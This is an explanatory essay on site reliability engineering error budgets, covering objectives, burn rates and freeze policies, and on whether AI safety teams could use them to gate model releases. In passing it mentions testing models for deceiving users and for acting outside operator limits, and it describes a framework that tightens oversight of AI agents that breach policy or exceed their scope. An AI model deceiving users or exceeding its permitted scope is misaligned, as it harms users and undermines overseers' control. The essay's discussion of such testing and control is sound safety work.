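# Error budgets in site reliability engineering, and whether AI safety teams could use one

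## Site reliability engineering and the idea of an error budget

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's practice of having software engineers run its live services, work that companies had traditionally given to system administrators. SRE also refers to the teams that do this work, and one of their main tools is the error budget. A product's owner decides in advance how much failure is acceptable over a period, often three months, and the developers may use that allowance as they like, mostly by releasing new software. If they use all of it, releases stop until the service recovers.

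Site reliability engineering (SRE) dates from 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss joined Google and took charge of a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had worked only in software until then, and he built the team he would have wanted to work in, as he recounts in *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's 2016 book on SRE. Between 50% and 60% of SREs came through Google's ordinary hiring for software engineers. The others had nearly met that standard and also had skills most programmers lack, usually knowledge of Unix internals or computer networking. Google caps their manual operations work at half their time so that they spend the rest writing software that makes this work unnecessary.

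By 2016 Google had more than 1,000 SREs, and other large internet companies had adopted the idea. Treynor Sloss had thought the book might sell 3,000 copies, but he later said on Google's podcast about SRE that he was off by two orders of magnitude. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) still lists the error budget among the methods that have supported the company's services so far.

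### Launches against stability

In the older arrangement, one department writes the software and another, operations, keeps it running. The company rewards developers for launching features that people use, and operations staff, who are on call for outages, when nothing breaks. Neither group can openly ask for what it wants, because "launch anything at any time" and "never touch a working system" both sound unreasonable, so they fight through procedure. Operations sets up a launch review, and its checklist can grow until it covers every problem that ever caused an outage. Developers then avoid the review by relabelling many of their launches as "flag flips" or "incremental updates", which don't require one.

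Google's *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter of the same book, adds that each side knows things the other doesn't. Developers know how much work went into a release, while SREs know how the service is behaving in production. Most teams reach some informal balance between speed and caution but can rarely show that it reflects more than who negotiates better.

Error budgets matter partly because releases can cause outages. Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes to a live system. The figure appears in the book's first chapter and in *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a sample policy that Google published, but neither gives the data behind it. Treynor Sloss jokes that he would make Google extremely reliable by shutting down the system that lets engineers change its code and going on holiday for a couple of months.

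Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to a caching setting that engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless but that crippled YouTube for 13 minutes. On June 12, 2025, a policy change with unintended blank fields reached the database tables behind Google Cloud's quota checks, spread around the world within seconds and sent the software into a crash loop (Google's incident report, quoted in Willison, 2025). The faulty code had passed a region-by-region rollout because it never ran during the rollout.

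Other companies have the same problem. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same tension, that any change may cause an incident but delaying it may mean missing an opportunity. It cites an industry report that ranks configuration and deployment changes as the largest category of outage triggers across cloud providers. In October 2021, a routine change to Meta's own network configuration made all its services unreachable for six hours. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of outage data, found that configuration errors were the most common cause of cloud failures, ahead of overload and network problems. This is slightly different from measuring how many outages are triggered by changes, since a wrong setting can go unnoticed for a long time before it does damage. We therefore have only Google's word for the 70% figure, but it would be surprising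 if the general direction were wrong.

### Indicator, objective and budget

To turn this conflict into arithmetic, a team first needs something to count. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity that stands for how well a service works. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter in the company's second SRE book, recommends a simple ratio:

SLI = good events / total events

For a website, a good event might be a request that the server answers successfully, or one that it answers within a tenth of a second. The service level objective (SLO) is the target value for the indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests in four weeks. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to missing a target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes the two by what happens when the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence,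 the target is almost certainly an SLO.

The error budget is whatever failure the objective leaves over:

error budget = 1 − SLO

permitted failures = (1 − SLO) × total events

Thurgood gives the example of a service with a 99.9% objective that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. Its budget is 0.1% of those requests, or 1,000 errors. Each incident can then be measured by the share of the budget it uses. Suppose the objective is that 99.999% of queries succeed in a quarter, which leaves a budget of 0.001%. A problem that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries to fail uses 0.0002 / 0.001, or 20%, of that budget, so five such problems would use all of it.

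A year of 365 days has 525,600 minutes, so a service with an availability target of 99.99% may be down for 52.56 of them. Engineers call these targets "nines", after the nines in the percentage, and each extra nine cuts the allowed downtime to a tenth.

| Objective | Error budget | Downtime allowed in a year | Errors allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 3.65 days | 10,000 |
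| 99.9% | 0.1% | 8.76 hours | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 52.56 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 5.26 minutes | 10 |

Google mostly measures availability by counting requests, because each of its services runs in many places at once and is rarely down everywhere.

The ratio is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to choose what counts as a good event and where to measure it. A team that counts failures in its server logs will miss every request that never reached the server. A program that imitates a user from outside will catch those failures, but may miss a fault that affects only some users. Counting requests also treats all failures equally. Google acknowledges that a failed sign-up is worse than a failed automatic check for new email, but calls the count a reasonable approximation in many cases.

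A harder example is a contacts app that may either fail to show some profile pictures or show one user's private contacts to another. Both failures could produce the same number of errors. Engineers would fix the picture bug quickly and carry on. For the leak, Google thinks it would be right to take the whole service down while they work on it, deliberately adding downtime to stop a worse kind of failure.

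### Why the target is below 100%

Google rejects perfect reliability as a goal for almost everything it runs, first because users couldn't perceive it. A request passes through a phone or laptop, a home network and an internet provider before it reaches Google, and any of these can fail. Google has measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. With that many errors already occurring, users can't tell a service that works 99.999% of the time from one that always works. Yet one further step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it.

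In Google's worked example, a service has revenue of $1M, every request is worth the same, and engineers propose raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The increase of 0.09 percentage points is worth $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The calculation is crude because it counts the revenue from failed requests but not the future revenue lost when customers leave for good after an outage. Google presents it in a discussion of its advertising business, where successful and failed requests translate directly into money, and admits that targets are harder to set where no such conversion exists.

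If changes cause most outages, a team that is allowed no failures cannot change anything, and its customers will eventually leave for something newer. The team would also spend all its time reacting, since any failure would breach its target.

Treynor Sloss calls the choice of reliability target a product question, not a technical one. In Google's *In Conversation*, an interview about SRE, he says the target depends on what users will be happy with, given what they pay and what else they could use. Whoever owns the target therefore needs the power to trade development speed against reliability. That person is usually the product's manager, or the chief technology officer in a small firm. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products, because YouTube was changing fast and new features mattered more. For a typical service in its office suite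 for companies, Google might promise customers 99.9% availability each quarter and set a stricter target internally.

Treynor Sloss does allow exceptions. The book names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, and the interview mentions only the pacemaker. He doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because a failure there can kill someone. The book is about web services and covers these exceptions in one parenthesis, but they need much more discussion when the subject is AI.

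Google wants a service with a target of 99.99% to beat it, but not by much, because a large unspent error budget means the team could have launched more features and cleaned up more old code. Exceeding the target by a lot also leads users to depend on performance the company never promised. Google's internal Chubby service was so dependable that its users assumed it would always be available, and Google began taking it offline on purpose.

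Treating failure as something to spend changes what developers and SREs want. A service with a 99.99% target that returns errors 0.01% of the time without any new releases has no budget left for launches, so developers have their own reason to fix those errors. They also have a reason to try a new feature on 1% of users first, since a mistake there uses little of the budget and leaves room for more attempts. SREs stop aiming for zero outages. When the budget runs out, releases stop under a rule both sides accepted beforehand, and Treynor Sloss holds that this prior agreement gives SREs the authority to refuse a release.

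### The same conflict at an AI developer

Companies that build large AI models divide the work in a similar way. Research and product teams train the models and provide them to customers. Safety staff test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They also test how it behaves, for instance whether it deceives users or acts outside the limits its operators have set. They report their findings to whoever decides on the release, and they build safeguards, including filters that block certain requests and systems that monitor the model in use.

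A frontier safety framework is supposed to tie those findings to decisions. In this document, a developer of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) publishes which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before training or release continues. A typical entry describes a threshold, such as a model being able to give serious help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and the protections the company must have in place once a model reaches it. This is closer in form to the old launch review than to an error budget, because somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the protections are good enough, and people with a launch date can dispute both judgments.

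AI safety teams also seem to face similar incentives to reliability teams. A release brings in customers and revenue, and the product team gets the credit. When safety staff do well, nothing goes wrong, and it is difficult to prove that something otherwise would have. A head of AI safety might well make the same complaint as Treynor Sloss, who on the podcast called reliability "important, but only occasionally urgent". He explained that because outages are rare, an organisation spends less and less time on reliability until it suffers a string of them, and then needs 18 months to recover if it is lucky.

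The formula is easy to apply to AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents inside companies (an agent is a model that carries out tasks by acting on other software), calculates the budget by multiplying 1 minus the objective by the number of decisions the agents make. Policy breaches and actions beyond an agent's permitted scope count against the budget, as do ordinary failures. As the budget shrinks, the agents get less freedom and people review more of their work. This restrains the agents, but restraining colleagues who want to release a model is a different problem. A failed request also does little damage and is easy to recognise, which may not be true of harm from an AI model.

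An AI developer might be able to agree in advance on an error budget that lets its safety staff halt a release once the budget is used up, without having to win the argument each time. Whether it can depends on what the budget would measure, who would set it, and who could make a product team stop when it ran out.

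## How an error budget policy stops and restarts releases

An error budget policy records what people have agreed to do when the error budget runs out, who settles disputes, and which changes are exempt. Google's published example, by Thurgood, is for an invented mobile game in which people play against each other. The policy covers both the server code, which the developers release every day, and the app, which they release every week.

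### Google's example policy

Releases go ahead as usual while the service meets its objective. If it has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within the objective. The only exceptions are security fixes and "P0" issues, Google's highest-priority bugs, which everybody drops other work to fix. The P0 exception is necessary because repairing a broken service usually means changing it. Thurgood describes the policy as permission for developers to put reliability first. He calls the halt undesirable in itself and says it is not a punishment.

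What the developers work on during the halt depends on what used up the budget:

| The team must work on reliability if | The team may keep building features if |
|---|---|
| its own code or a mistake in procedure used up the budget | a company-wide network problem caused the outage |
| the review of an outage finds a way to depend less on some other service | another team's service caused the outage, and that team has frozen its own releases |
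| the count left out errors that would have broken the objective | the errors came from traffic outside the objective, such as load tests |
| | the count included errors that affected no users |

The bottom entry in each column deals with miscounted errors. When deciding whether it has to do reliability work, a team must count errors its monitoring missed and can exclude errors nobody experienced.

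These exemptions let developers keep writing features but not release them. Read literally, the policy stops releases even after a network failure that the developers had no part in. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a similar rule, under which network and data centre failures also use up the budget and may reduce the number of releases for the rest of the quarter. This is hard on the developers, but users can't play the game during an outage, no matter who caused it.

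Other clauses apply well before the budget is gone. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, with at least one P0 task to address the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must put a P0 item in its plan for the next quarter.

Disagreements about the calculation or about what the policy requires go to the chief technology officer. Google's *Implementing SLOs* instead recommends that if people disagree about applying the policy once the budget has run out, they return to the stage where the product manager, the developers and the SREs all approve it. This seems weaker, because anyone who dislikes a freeze could reopen the policy just when it should take effect.

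### Why stopping releases helps

A freeze only makes sense if releases cause most failures, which is why Thurgood's policy cites Google's estimate that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. If that is right, and if those outages are about as large as the others, stopping all changes would prevent about 70% of new errors, while old errors gradually became too old to count. The real effect would be smaller because a freeze still allows urgent fixes, which are also changes. If a service's errors came mainly from failing hardware, a freeze would delay developers and do little for users.

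Google Cloud's *エラー バジェットの使い過ぎが意味するもの* (2018), a Japanese collection of the company's posts on reliability, makes the same argument and adds that a halt keeps out new code that might contain another bug, so engineers should patch the version already running instead of putting the fix in a new release.

### Rolling and calendar windows

How long a freeze lasts depends on which days the team counts. A calendar window starts again on a fixed date, such as the first of the month, whereas a rolling window covers the most recent days. Google recommends a rolling window of four weeks, because a user who suffers an outage on the last day of the month still remembers it the next day. Four weeks, unlike 30 days, also always contain the same number of weekends, when traffic may differ. Calendar windows are easier to fit into business planning, but halfway through a quarter the team doesn't know how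 many requests are still to come, so it can't calculate the budget exactly.

*Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) points out that resetting the budget each calendar month also makes freezes arbitrary. A team that overspends on day 1 can't release anything for the rest of the month, while one that overspends on day 28 may not have to stop at all, because its next release might fall in the new month.

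With a rolling window, a team that has overspent by 20 minutes of downtime waits to resume releases until 20 minutes of old downtime have dropped out of the window. Hilton and colleagues expect most teams to wait a little longer, until 20% of the budget is free again, so that a minor mishap doesn't bring back the freeze. They concede that a company may not accept this approach when a single day uses up a whole month's budget, because releases would then stop for a month.

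### Burn rate

Engineers would rather not discover the problem when the budget reaches zero, so they also watch how fast it is going. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate that the objective allows:

burn rate = error rate / (1 − SLO)

time until a full budget runs out = length of the period / burn rate

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calculates how long the budget lasts at higher error rates for a service with an objective of 99.9% over 30 days. An error rate of 0.2% uses up the budget in 15 days, a rate of 1% in 3 days, and a total outage in 43 minutes.

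The obvious alert would go off whenever more than 0.1% of requests had failed in the last ten minutes. But an engineer could receive 144 of those a day from a service that still met its objective. Google therefore bases its alerts on how much of the budget has gone. Two per cent of a 30-day budget is what the service can afford to use in 14.4 hours, so if it uses that much in one hour, its burn rate is 14.4. The same calculation gives slightly lower figures for a 28-day budget:

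| Budget used | Time taken | Burn rate (30-day budget) | Burn rate (28-day budget) | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 13.44 | Page the engineer on call |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 5.6 | Page the engineer on call |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.93 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Google Cloud's monitoring product can't run the three-day alert. According to its documentation page *alerting on budget burn rate*, these alerts can use only the last 24 hours of data.

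A bigger problem is that burn rates mean little when a service gets few requests. With 10 requests an hour and an objective of 99.9%, one failure uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget and pages an engineer immediately, even though single requests fail for many unimportant reasons. Google suggests adding artificial requests or counting several small services together. But artificial requests may succeed while real users are getting errors, and one small service can fail completely without much effect on the combined figure.

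### One month under the policy

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests every 28 days, spread evenly, or about 35,700 a day. Its objective is 99.9%, so it has a budget of 1,000 errors. It uses a rolling window and Thurgood's policy, and its only errors come from the two failures below.

| Day | What happens | Errors in the last 28 days | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | An incident causes 250 errors | 250 | Hold a postmortem, as 25% of the budget has gone; releases continue |
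| 10 | A new release goes out and fails 0.6% of requests | 250, rising by 214 a day | Hold another postmortem once the release has caused more than 200 errors, late that evening |
| 13 (midday) | The budget runs out | 1,000 | Stop all releases except security and P0 fixes |
| 14 | The developers ship a repair first thing in the morning | 1,107 | Keep the freeze and work on reliability |
| 31 | The 250 errors from day 3 drop out | 857 | Nothing further; releases may resume |

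The bad release has a burn rate of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so it would use up a full budget in 28 / 6 ≈ 4.7 days. But the incident on day 3 left only 750 errors in the budget, which the release uses up in 3.5 days.

The engineer on call gets a page about five and a half hours after the release, when it has caused around 50 errors. Usually the engineer would restore the old version, and the month would end with 300 errors and no freeze. For this example, we have to assume that the release also changed how the service stores its data, so the team can't restore the old version and needs four days to write a repair.

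The fault lasts four days, and the freeze lasts about seventeen and a half. If the team also waits until 20% of the budget is free, it can't release anything until day 38, when the bad release's errors begin to drop out of the count. The bad release would also affect the next quarter's plan, because the fault used 26% of the 3,250 errors budgeted for a 13-week quarter.

With a calendar window that began on day 1, the freeze would end on day 29 regardless of what the team did. If the developers had shipped the same release on day 25, the budget would have run out around midday on day 28 and the freeze would have lasted about twelve hours.

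### A policy with four thresholds

Under Thurgood's policy, this service stops releasing at its 1,001st error. Google's Customer Reliability Engineering team, which works with cloud customers, has published a more lenient policy that brings in the developers first and then the executives. Alex Bramley, who co-wrote it, told the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering that the policy is a lightly edited version of what his team did for Google Play, the company's app store. People mostly use the store on phones with wireless connections and expect occasional failures, so the team could be flexible. Google Cloud warns that the policy is probably a poor model for a service with an objective of 99.99% or higher.

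| Threshold | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An automated alert shows that the objective is at risk | SREs investigate and try to repair the service. They tell the developers, who don't have to do anything yet |
| 2 | SREs decide they need help, and both teams agree that the objective reflects what users need | The engineers on call in both teams make finding the cause their priority |
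| 3 | Threshold 2 has applied for at least a week and the 30-day budget has gone | SREs stop feature releases, allow only carefully checked patches and ask developers to postpone everything that isn't urgent |
| 4 | Threshold 3 has applied for at least a week, and either the 90-day budget has gone or the developers refuse to stop feature work | SREs may ask executives for more people, or stop supporting the service |

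The policy also defines being back within the objective in an unusual way, based on the cause of the failure rather than the error count. The team must have found the cause and either fixed the whole class of problem or automated the recovery. If the problem is very unlikely to threaten the objective again, waiting a week is enough. If somebody brings the service down by changing a setting, changing it back isn't enough. The engineers also have to make sure that the next bad setting can't do the same damage, for instance by introducing changes to settings gradually.

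*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) considers a hypothetical service with an objective of 99.9% that loses half its error budget to everyday background errors. Another team's faulty release makes half of all requests fail for an hour. This uses 70% of the 30-day budget, so with the background errors the service exceeds its budget. Thurgood's policy would stop releases at this point, but under the four-threshold policy they continue if the other team has found the cause and the SREs think it unlikely to recur. If nobody can explain the outage, the SREs stop feature releases after a week and may keep them stopped until the outage leaves the 30-day window.

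Under this more lenient policy, the invented service would have avoided a freeze if the developers had fixed both the bug and the underlying weakness. The stricter policy would have frozen releases on the same numbers. The lenient policy also relies much more on the SREs' judgement, because someone has to decide whether an outage is likely to happen again.

Threshold 3 is mainly for faults that persist. In another of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios, a bug raises the error rate to 0.15%, a burn rate of 1.5, and nobody can find it. After about 5 days the service has used its 7-day budget and the SRE on call gets a ticket. The SREs ask the developers for help on day 7. The developers suspect a performance problem and ship improvements on day 16, but these don't help, and by then undoing two weeks of daily releases is impractical.

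On day 20 the 30-day budget runs out, SREs stop releases, and two developers and an SRE start working on the bug full time. The service becomes more efficient but still returns too many errors. On day 60 the 90-day budget runs out too, and the SREs ask the executives for many more developers. The developers trace the problem to the way the server and the app interact, and rebuild some features to eliminate the errors.

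For at least 40 days, the freeze keeps new bugs out but doesn't fix the old one, which predates it. It frees developers to look for the cause. In the podcast, Bramley calls this kind of slow leak more insidious than a big outage. After a four-hour outage, nobody dares insist on shipping a feature, but when the error rate is only slightly too high, people can plausibly argue that their feature shouldn't have to wait.

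### Slowing releases instead of stopping them

Google calls the plain freeze "bang/bang" control, the engineering term for a mechanism that is either fully on or fully off, like a simple thermostat. It considers other methods subtler and more effective, such as slowing releases when the budget is nearly gone.

Hilton and colleagues regard a freeze as a last resort and suggest several steps to try first. A team that normally spends 95% of its time on features could agree to spend half its time on reliability until the service recovers. It could pay for spare capacity, if that would prevent the kind of failure it has been having. Or it could put one person in charge of working out what went wrong, after the business has promised to prioritize whatever that person recommends.

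They are cautious partly because freezes also create risks. If developers keep writing features they can't release, the changes pile up and then all reach users at once. Google expects an unusually high number of failures in the week after it freezes a service for an event such as Black Friday. This is a problem for Thurgood's policy, which lets developers keep working on features during a freeze if another team or the network caused the outage.

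A team can also end a freeze early, before the figures have recovered. Google Cloud advises SREs to consider this once the team has found and fixed the cause. Doing so in effect borrows from the budget of the coming weeks, so SREs can refuse if the service was already using nearly all its budget before the trouble started and has little to borrow.

Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet" that lets product managers override the freeze for a feature that can't wait, perhaps because the company has promised it for a conference. They would make it rare and difficult to use, and treat every use as a failure that needs a postmortem.

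## The case that an agreed number gives specialists authority

An error budget policy is only useful if developers stop releasing when the budget runs out. Treynor Sloss thinks they will, because their own side chose the target. Niall Murphy, another Google engineer, asked him in an interview for Google's website how a company with a new SRE team could give it the "moral authority" to refuse a release. Treynor Sloss replied that this was easy, because the SREs only have to point out that the service has fallen below the level of reliability the product's own side said it needed.

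### From a target to a refusal

Once product management has set the objective, a monitoring system counts the failures. Google calls this system a "neutral third party", since software counts a failed request the same way no matter who wants the launch. That is a little generous, because SREs, who are one of the two sides, are responsible for the monitoring. The description is still fair if both sides have agreed what counts as a failure and both can see the figures.

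Treynor Sloss says that SRE "measures and enforces" but doesn't judge the developers' work. As long as the service meets its objective, he assumes that the developers are making good decisions about risk, even if an SRE would have tested more. With an error budget, SREs don't need to win the four arguments that Google says they usually have with developers: how well the software should cope with unexpected events, how much to test it, how often to release it, and how long to try a release on a few users first.

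SREs would often lose arguments about individual releases, because developers know more about each one, and Treynor Sloss sees no point in having SREs guess. When the budget runs out, SREs stop all releases except urgent repairs because they still can't tell which of the waiting ones are dangerous. A more selective freeze would bring back the arguments that the budget was supposed to end.

### Why the agreement has to come first

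When a product manager chooses an objective of 99.9% in January, nobody knows which feature a freeze might delay, so the manager can think about what users need and what more reliability would cost. By March the budget may have run out just before the company launches a feature it has promised to a large customer, and there will be plenty of reasons to make an exception.

Without an earlier agreement, an SRE who objected in March would have to show people who know the code better that the new feature was too dangerous. An agreed budget of 1,000 errors means the SRE only has to show that the service has returned 1,001. The manager decided in January that more than 1,000 errors would be bad for users, and would now have to explain what has changed.

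Treynor Sloss calls this "a physics problem". The errors have already happened, so both teams have to wait for the figures to recover, and the developers can use some of that time to make sure the next release doesn't fail too. The comparison works for the error count, which nobody can undo, but not for the freeze, because somebody could still release the software.

The commitment also has a loophole. Google says a team that is having trouble launching features may loosen its objective, which gives it a larger budget. This is sensible if the old objective was stricter than users needed. But if product managers can loosen the objective during a freeze, the commitment doesn't constrain them much.

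Dave Rensin, who founded Google's Customer Reliability Engineering team, gives a better rule in the 2019 talk *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin*. He would review the target at least once a quarter but change it only because of how users react. If an outage makes the service miss its target and nobody minds, the target may be too strict. If users are angry even though the service met its target, the target is probably too loose. A huge outage is not in itself a reason to change the target, and neither is the cost of meeting it.

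If most of an error budget's authority comes from the agreement behind it, a company might not need specialists to enforce it. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* argues that an error budget can work without a separate SRE team if the developers and the product owner have the discipline to stop releasing features when they miss the objective. This fits Treynor Sloss's view that the authority comes from the earlier decision. However, a team with that much discipline has the least need for someone else to stop its releases.

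### Developers policing one another

Treynor Sloss was surprised that the error budget led developers to ask for more testing. A Google service often has many small teams working on different features, and they all share one budget. A developer who plans to launch something next week doesn't want another team to use up the budget this week with a badly tested feature, so the developer takes the request to the manager in charge of all the teams.

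To see why the manager matters, suppose five teams share a service, and one of them is deciding whether to spend a week testing its next feature. Skipping the tests would save that team a week but add 20 percentage points to the chance of a three-week freeze. The team would lose only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 weeks on average, so it will be tempted to skip them. The other four teams would lose 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 weeks between them and gain nothing. In this example, the threat of a freeze isn't enough to make the first team run its tests, but it gives the other four a good reason to complain.

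Developers can also argue this better than SREs can, because they know much more about one another's work. A team can't easily convince neighbouring teams that a risky feature is only an "incremental update". Since SREs no longer second-guess releases, developers have less reason to hide information from them.

Treynor Sloss says that freezes are very rare at Google. This could be because developers police one another well, because the objectives are easy to meet, or because SREs sometimes let an overspent budget pass. He gives no figures that would help us tell which.

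### The other levers at Google

SREs could also make work harder for developers who ignored them. Google has never had enough SREs, and Treynor Sloss used the shortage to send them where they would do the most good and keep them off projects that offered only routine operations work. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* says that more development teams ask for SREs than can have them, and that this is by design. Developers want SREs partly because, by Treynor Sloss's rough estimate, one SRE can replace two developers doing the same work.

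An SRE team also inspects a service before agreeing to run it. In this "production readiness review", one to three SREs check, for example, whether an update reaches too much of the system at once and whether the monitoring catches every failure that users can see. They also discuss the service's objective with the developers, so the review is one chance for the two sides to agree on a number. The two sides then negotiate a list of improvements. Google Cloud says most of these are assigned to the developers, although some can wait until the SREs have taken over.

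This sounds a lot like the old launch review, including the checklist, except that a team that doesn't pass can still launch its service but must run it alone. Developers have less reason to dodge this review because passing it gets them help they want with running the service.

SREs on a bad project can move to another SRE team, and those who are software engineers can return to ordinary development. Google makes this realistic by paying SREs and developers equally and checking that they are promoted at the same rate. Treynor Sloss says he often uses this freedom as a threat, warning developers that if they build a system that is horrible to operate, the SREs will leave and he will let them. Once too few SREs remain, the developers have to run the system themselves.

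Google also has a milder version of this threat. When an SRE team's operations work exceeds the 50% cap, Google sends the excess back to the developers. Their managers receive the extra bug reports, and the developers take turns answering alerts until the SREs' load is back under the cap.

*A Free Translation of 'The Keys to SRE' at SRECon14* (2025), a summary of Treynor Sloss's 2014 talk, explains why this tends to correct itself. Developers who are busy with operations make fewer changes, so they cause fewer incidents, and any improvements they make to the code reduce the work further. The summary adds that developers should always do at least 5% of the operations work, so that they know what running the service is like and can take on more when necessary.

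These levers give developers a reason to listen to SREs even when plenty of the error budget is left. But because Google used them all alongside the budget, we can't tell how well the budget would have worked without them.

### Whether AI safety staff have these levers

Most of these levers work because SREs do a job that developers would otherwise have to do themselves and would rather avoid, such as getting up at night when a service fails. A safety team that tests models before release doesn't offer a product team anything as welcome. Safety researchers may well be as scarce as SREs, but scarcity gives people bargaining power only over those who want their help. If the safety team transferred elsewhere, the product team might even find it easier to launch.

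The readiness review has the closest equivalent in AI safety, where staff already test models before release. If a company's frontier safety framework makes those tests compulsory, safety staff have more formal power than SREs, whose review a team can skip if it is willing to run its own service. But making the tests compulsory turns them into a launch gate again, and a product team that gains nothing from passing will be tempted to argue that its new model is only a small update and doesn't need the full set of tests.

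Returning work to the developers could succeed for part of the job. Suppose a safety team runs a chatbot's filters and reviews the conversations they flag, and a new model doubles the number flagged. The safety team could make the product team's engineers review the extra ones. The engineers would then want a model that caused fewer problems, but they would also want less sensitive filters, so the safety team would have to keep control of the filter settings. SREs face less risk from insensitive monitoring because users complain when a service is down, even if the monitoring misses it. People who use a chatbot to do something harmful are unlikely to report that it helped them.

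The freedom to transfer would be a serious threat only in a case like this one, where the safety team does daily work that somebody has to take over. AI safety staff therefore seem to have a strong equivalent of the readiness review and weak versions of the rest, at least on teams that mostly test and advise.

### Error budgets for lawyers and marketers

Rensin argues that companies can use error budgets well beyond engineering, because SRE is a way of running a business that happened to begin among engineers. He rejects perfection as a goal for any department, as Google does for its web services, and says that employees whose bosses demand it will eventually lie about their results. Any department can instead look for the number of mistakes at which its customers begin to mind, and treat anything below that number as its budget.

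For a marketing department, Rensin suggests counting the minutes that bad publicity circulates, weighted by how many people see it, and dividing by the total for all publicity. For a legal department, a company could measure how long employees wait for an answer and how often the answer is no. These are mostly proposals. Rensin says he knows of no company, including Google, that sets marketing objectives this way, and he admits he doesn't know what the policy should be if a company used up its budget for lawsuits.

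Rensin does have one real example, from when he started running customer support for Google Cloud. His engineers could only send updates about outages in wording that the lawyers had approved in advance, and the results sounded robotic. He told the lawyers he would give them pagers so they could approve each message at three in the morning. They didn't like this, so he offered them an error budget instead. The engineers would write whatever they thought would help, and the lawyers would read it the next day. The company would tolerate about 10 unacceptable messages a month, and if there were more, Rensin would find another arrangement that satisfied the lawyers.

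For about seven months the lawyers found nothing to reject. Rensin concluded that his team was being too cautious and told it to take more risks. One engineer built an AI system to answer a small share of support cases. Customer satisfaction was at first 35 points lower with its answers than with human ones. After about 18 months of work, the system was rated higher than any of Google's human support engineers. The team later used AI to suggest wording for outage updates, which people still checked, and the lawyers began to reject two or three messages a month.

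This case resembles AI safety more than a web server does, because the lawyers were specialists who had to judge each message for themselves. But the budget reduced their power, because they gave up a veto over every message in return for a monthly limit with no agreed penalty. The support team never reached the limit, so nobody learned what would have happened if it had. The lawyers could accept this because an awkward sentence about an outage does limited damage. A safety team that gave up its checks before release would take a much larger risk.

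An audience member asked Rensin about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target, because they find ways to game it. He answered that the best remedy is to remove the rewards and punishments that make gaming worthwhile. This is hard to reconcile with Treynor Sloss's argument, because developers who police one another to avoid a freeze might, for the same reason, want the monitoring to miss a few errors.

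### Five conditions

The case for the agreed number depends on five conditions, which Google's web services mostly meet:

1. The people whom the target will bind set it in advance. If safety staff imposed a target, a product team could dismiss it as their opinion. If the company chose one after an incident, everybody would be arguing about that incident.

2. The measurement is neutral. Both sides have to accept the count, and neither can be able to change it when it becomes inconvenient. This is easier with failed requests than with messages that a lawyer dislikes.

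3. Failures are frequent enough to count. A service with a budget of 1,000 errors a month can learn a lot from its first 300. If a failure happens once in ten years on average, about 99% of months will pass without one. If it became ten times as likely, 92% still would, so a clean month says very little about the risk. Some proposals for AI therefore budget an estimate of the risk instead of a count.

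4. A freeze restores the measured quantity. This usually works for a web service, but even there the rule can break down. Another listener asked Rensin about a Google Cloud outage that had used perhaps 50 times its monthly budget. If the team had to pay back each month's budget with a month without releases, it would release nothing for about four years. Rensin said that in such cases Google in effect declares bankruptcy. It writes off the debt and investigates how it came to build such a fragile system.

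5. Someone above both teams upholds the rule. Treynor Sloss recalls in Google's interview that a few disputes went up to the vice president for infrastructure and eventually the chief executive. "They always back the SRE team, so people don't even bother trying anymore," he says, and he warns that other companies may not offer the same support. Google's chapter on risk makes a similar admission in parentheses, where it says that developers will only police themselves if SREs have the authority to stop launches. But that authority is what the agreed number was supposed to provide.

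## The case that the number works only when management enforces it

The last condition, that someone above both teams upholds the rule, may matter more than all the others. A sceptic would say that an error budget records the authority SREs already have and can't give them more. When the budget runs out and a product manager still wants to launch, the manager can appeal to an executive who outranks both teams. An executive who cares more about the launch will let it go ahead whatever the error count, so the budget at most saves the SREs an argument they would have won anyway.

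On this view, Treynor Sloss has cause and effect backwards. Google's executives backed the SREs in every dispute that reached them, and developers noticed, so the number came to look powerful. Google's admission that developers police themselves only if SREs can stop launches fits this account well.

If the sceptic is right, companies that copy Google's error budget calculations without the executive support should produce many reports but rarely freeze releases. Product managers should also be able to get out of most freezes without asking anyone to overrule the policy.

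### Loosening the objective

The easiest way to end a release freeze is to lower the objective, which Google allows when a team is having trouble launching features. Take the service from the earlier example, which receives 1,000,000 requests every 28 days and had returned 1,107 errors by the morning its developers shipped the repair. Its objective of 99.9% allowed only 1,000, so releases had to wait another 17 days. If the product manager had lowered the objective to 99.85%, the budget would have risen to 1,500 errors and releases could have resumed that morning without anyone breaking the policy.

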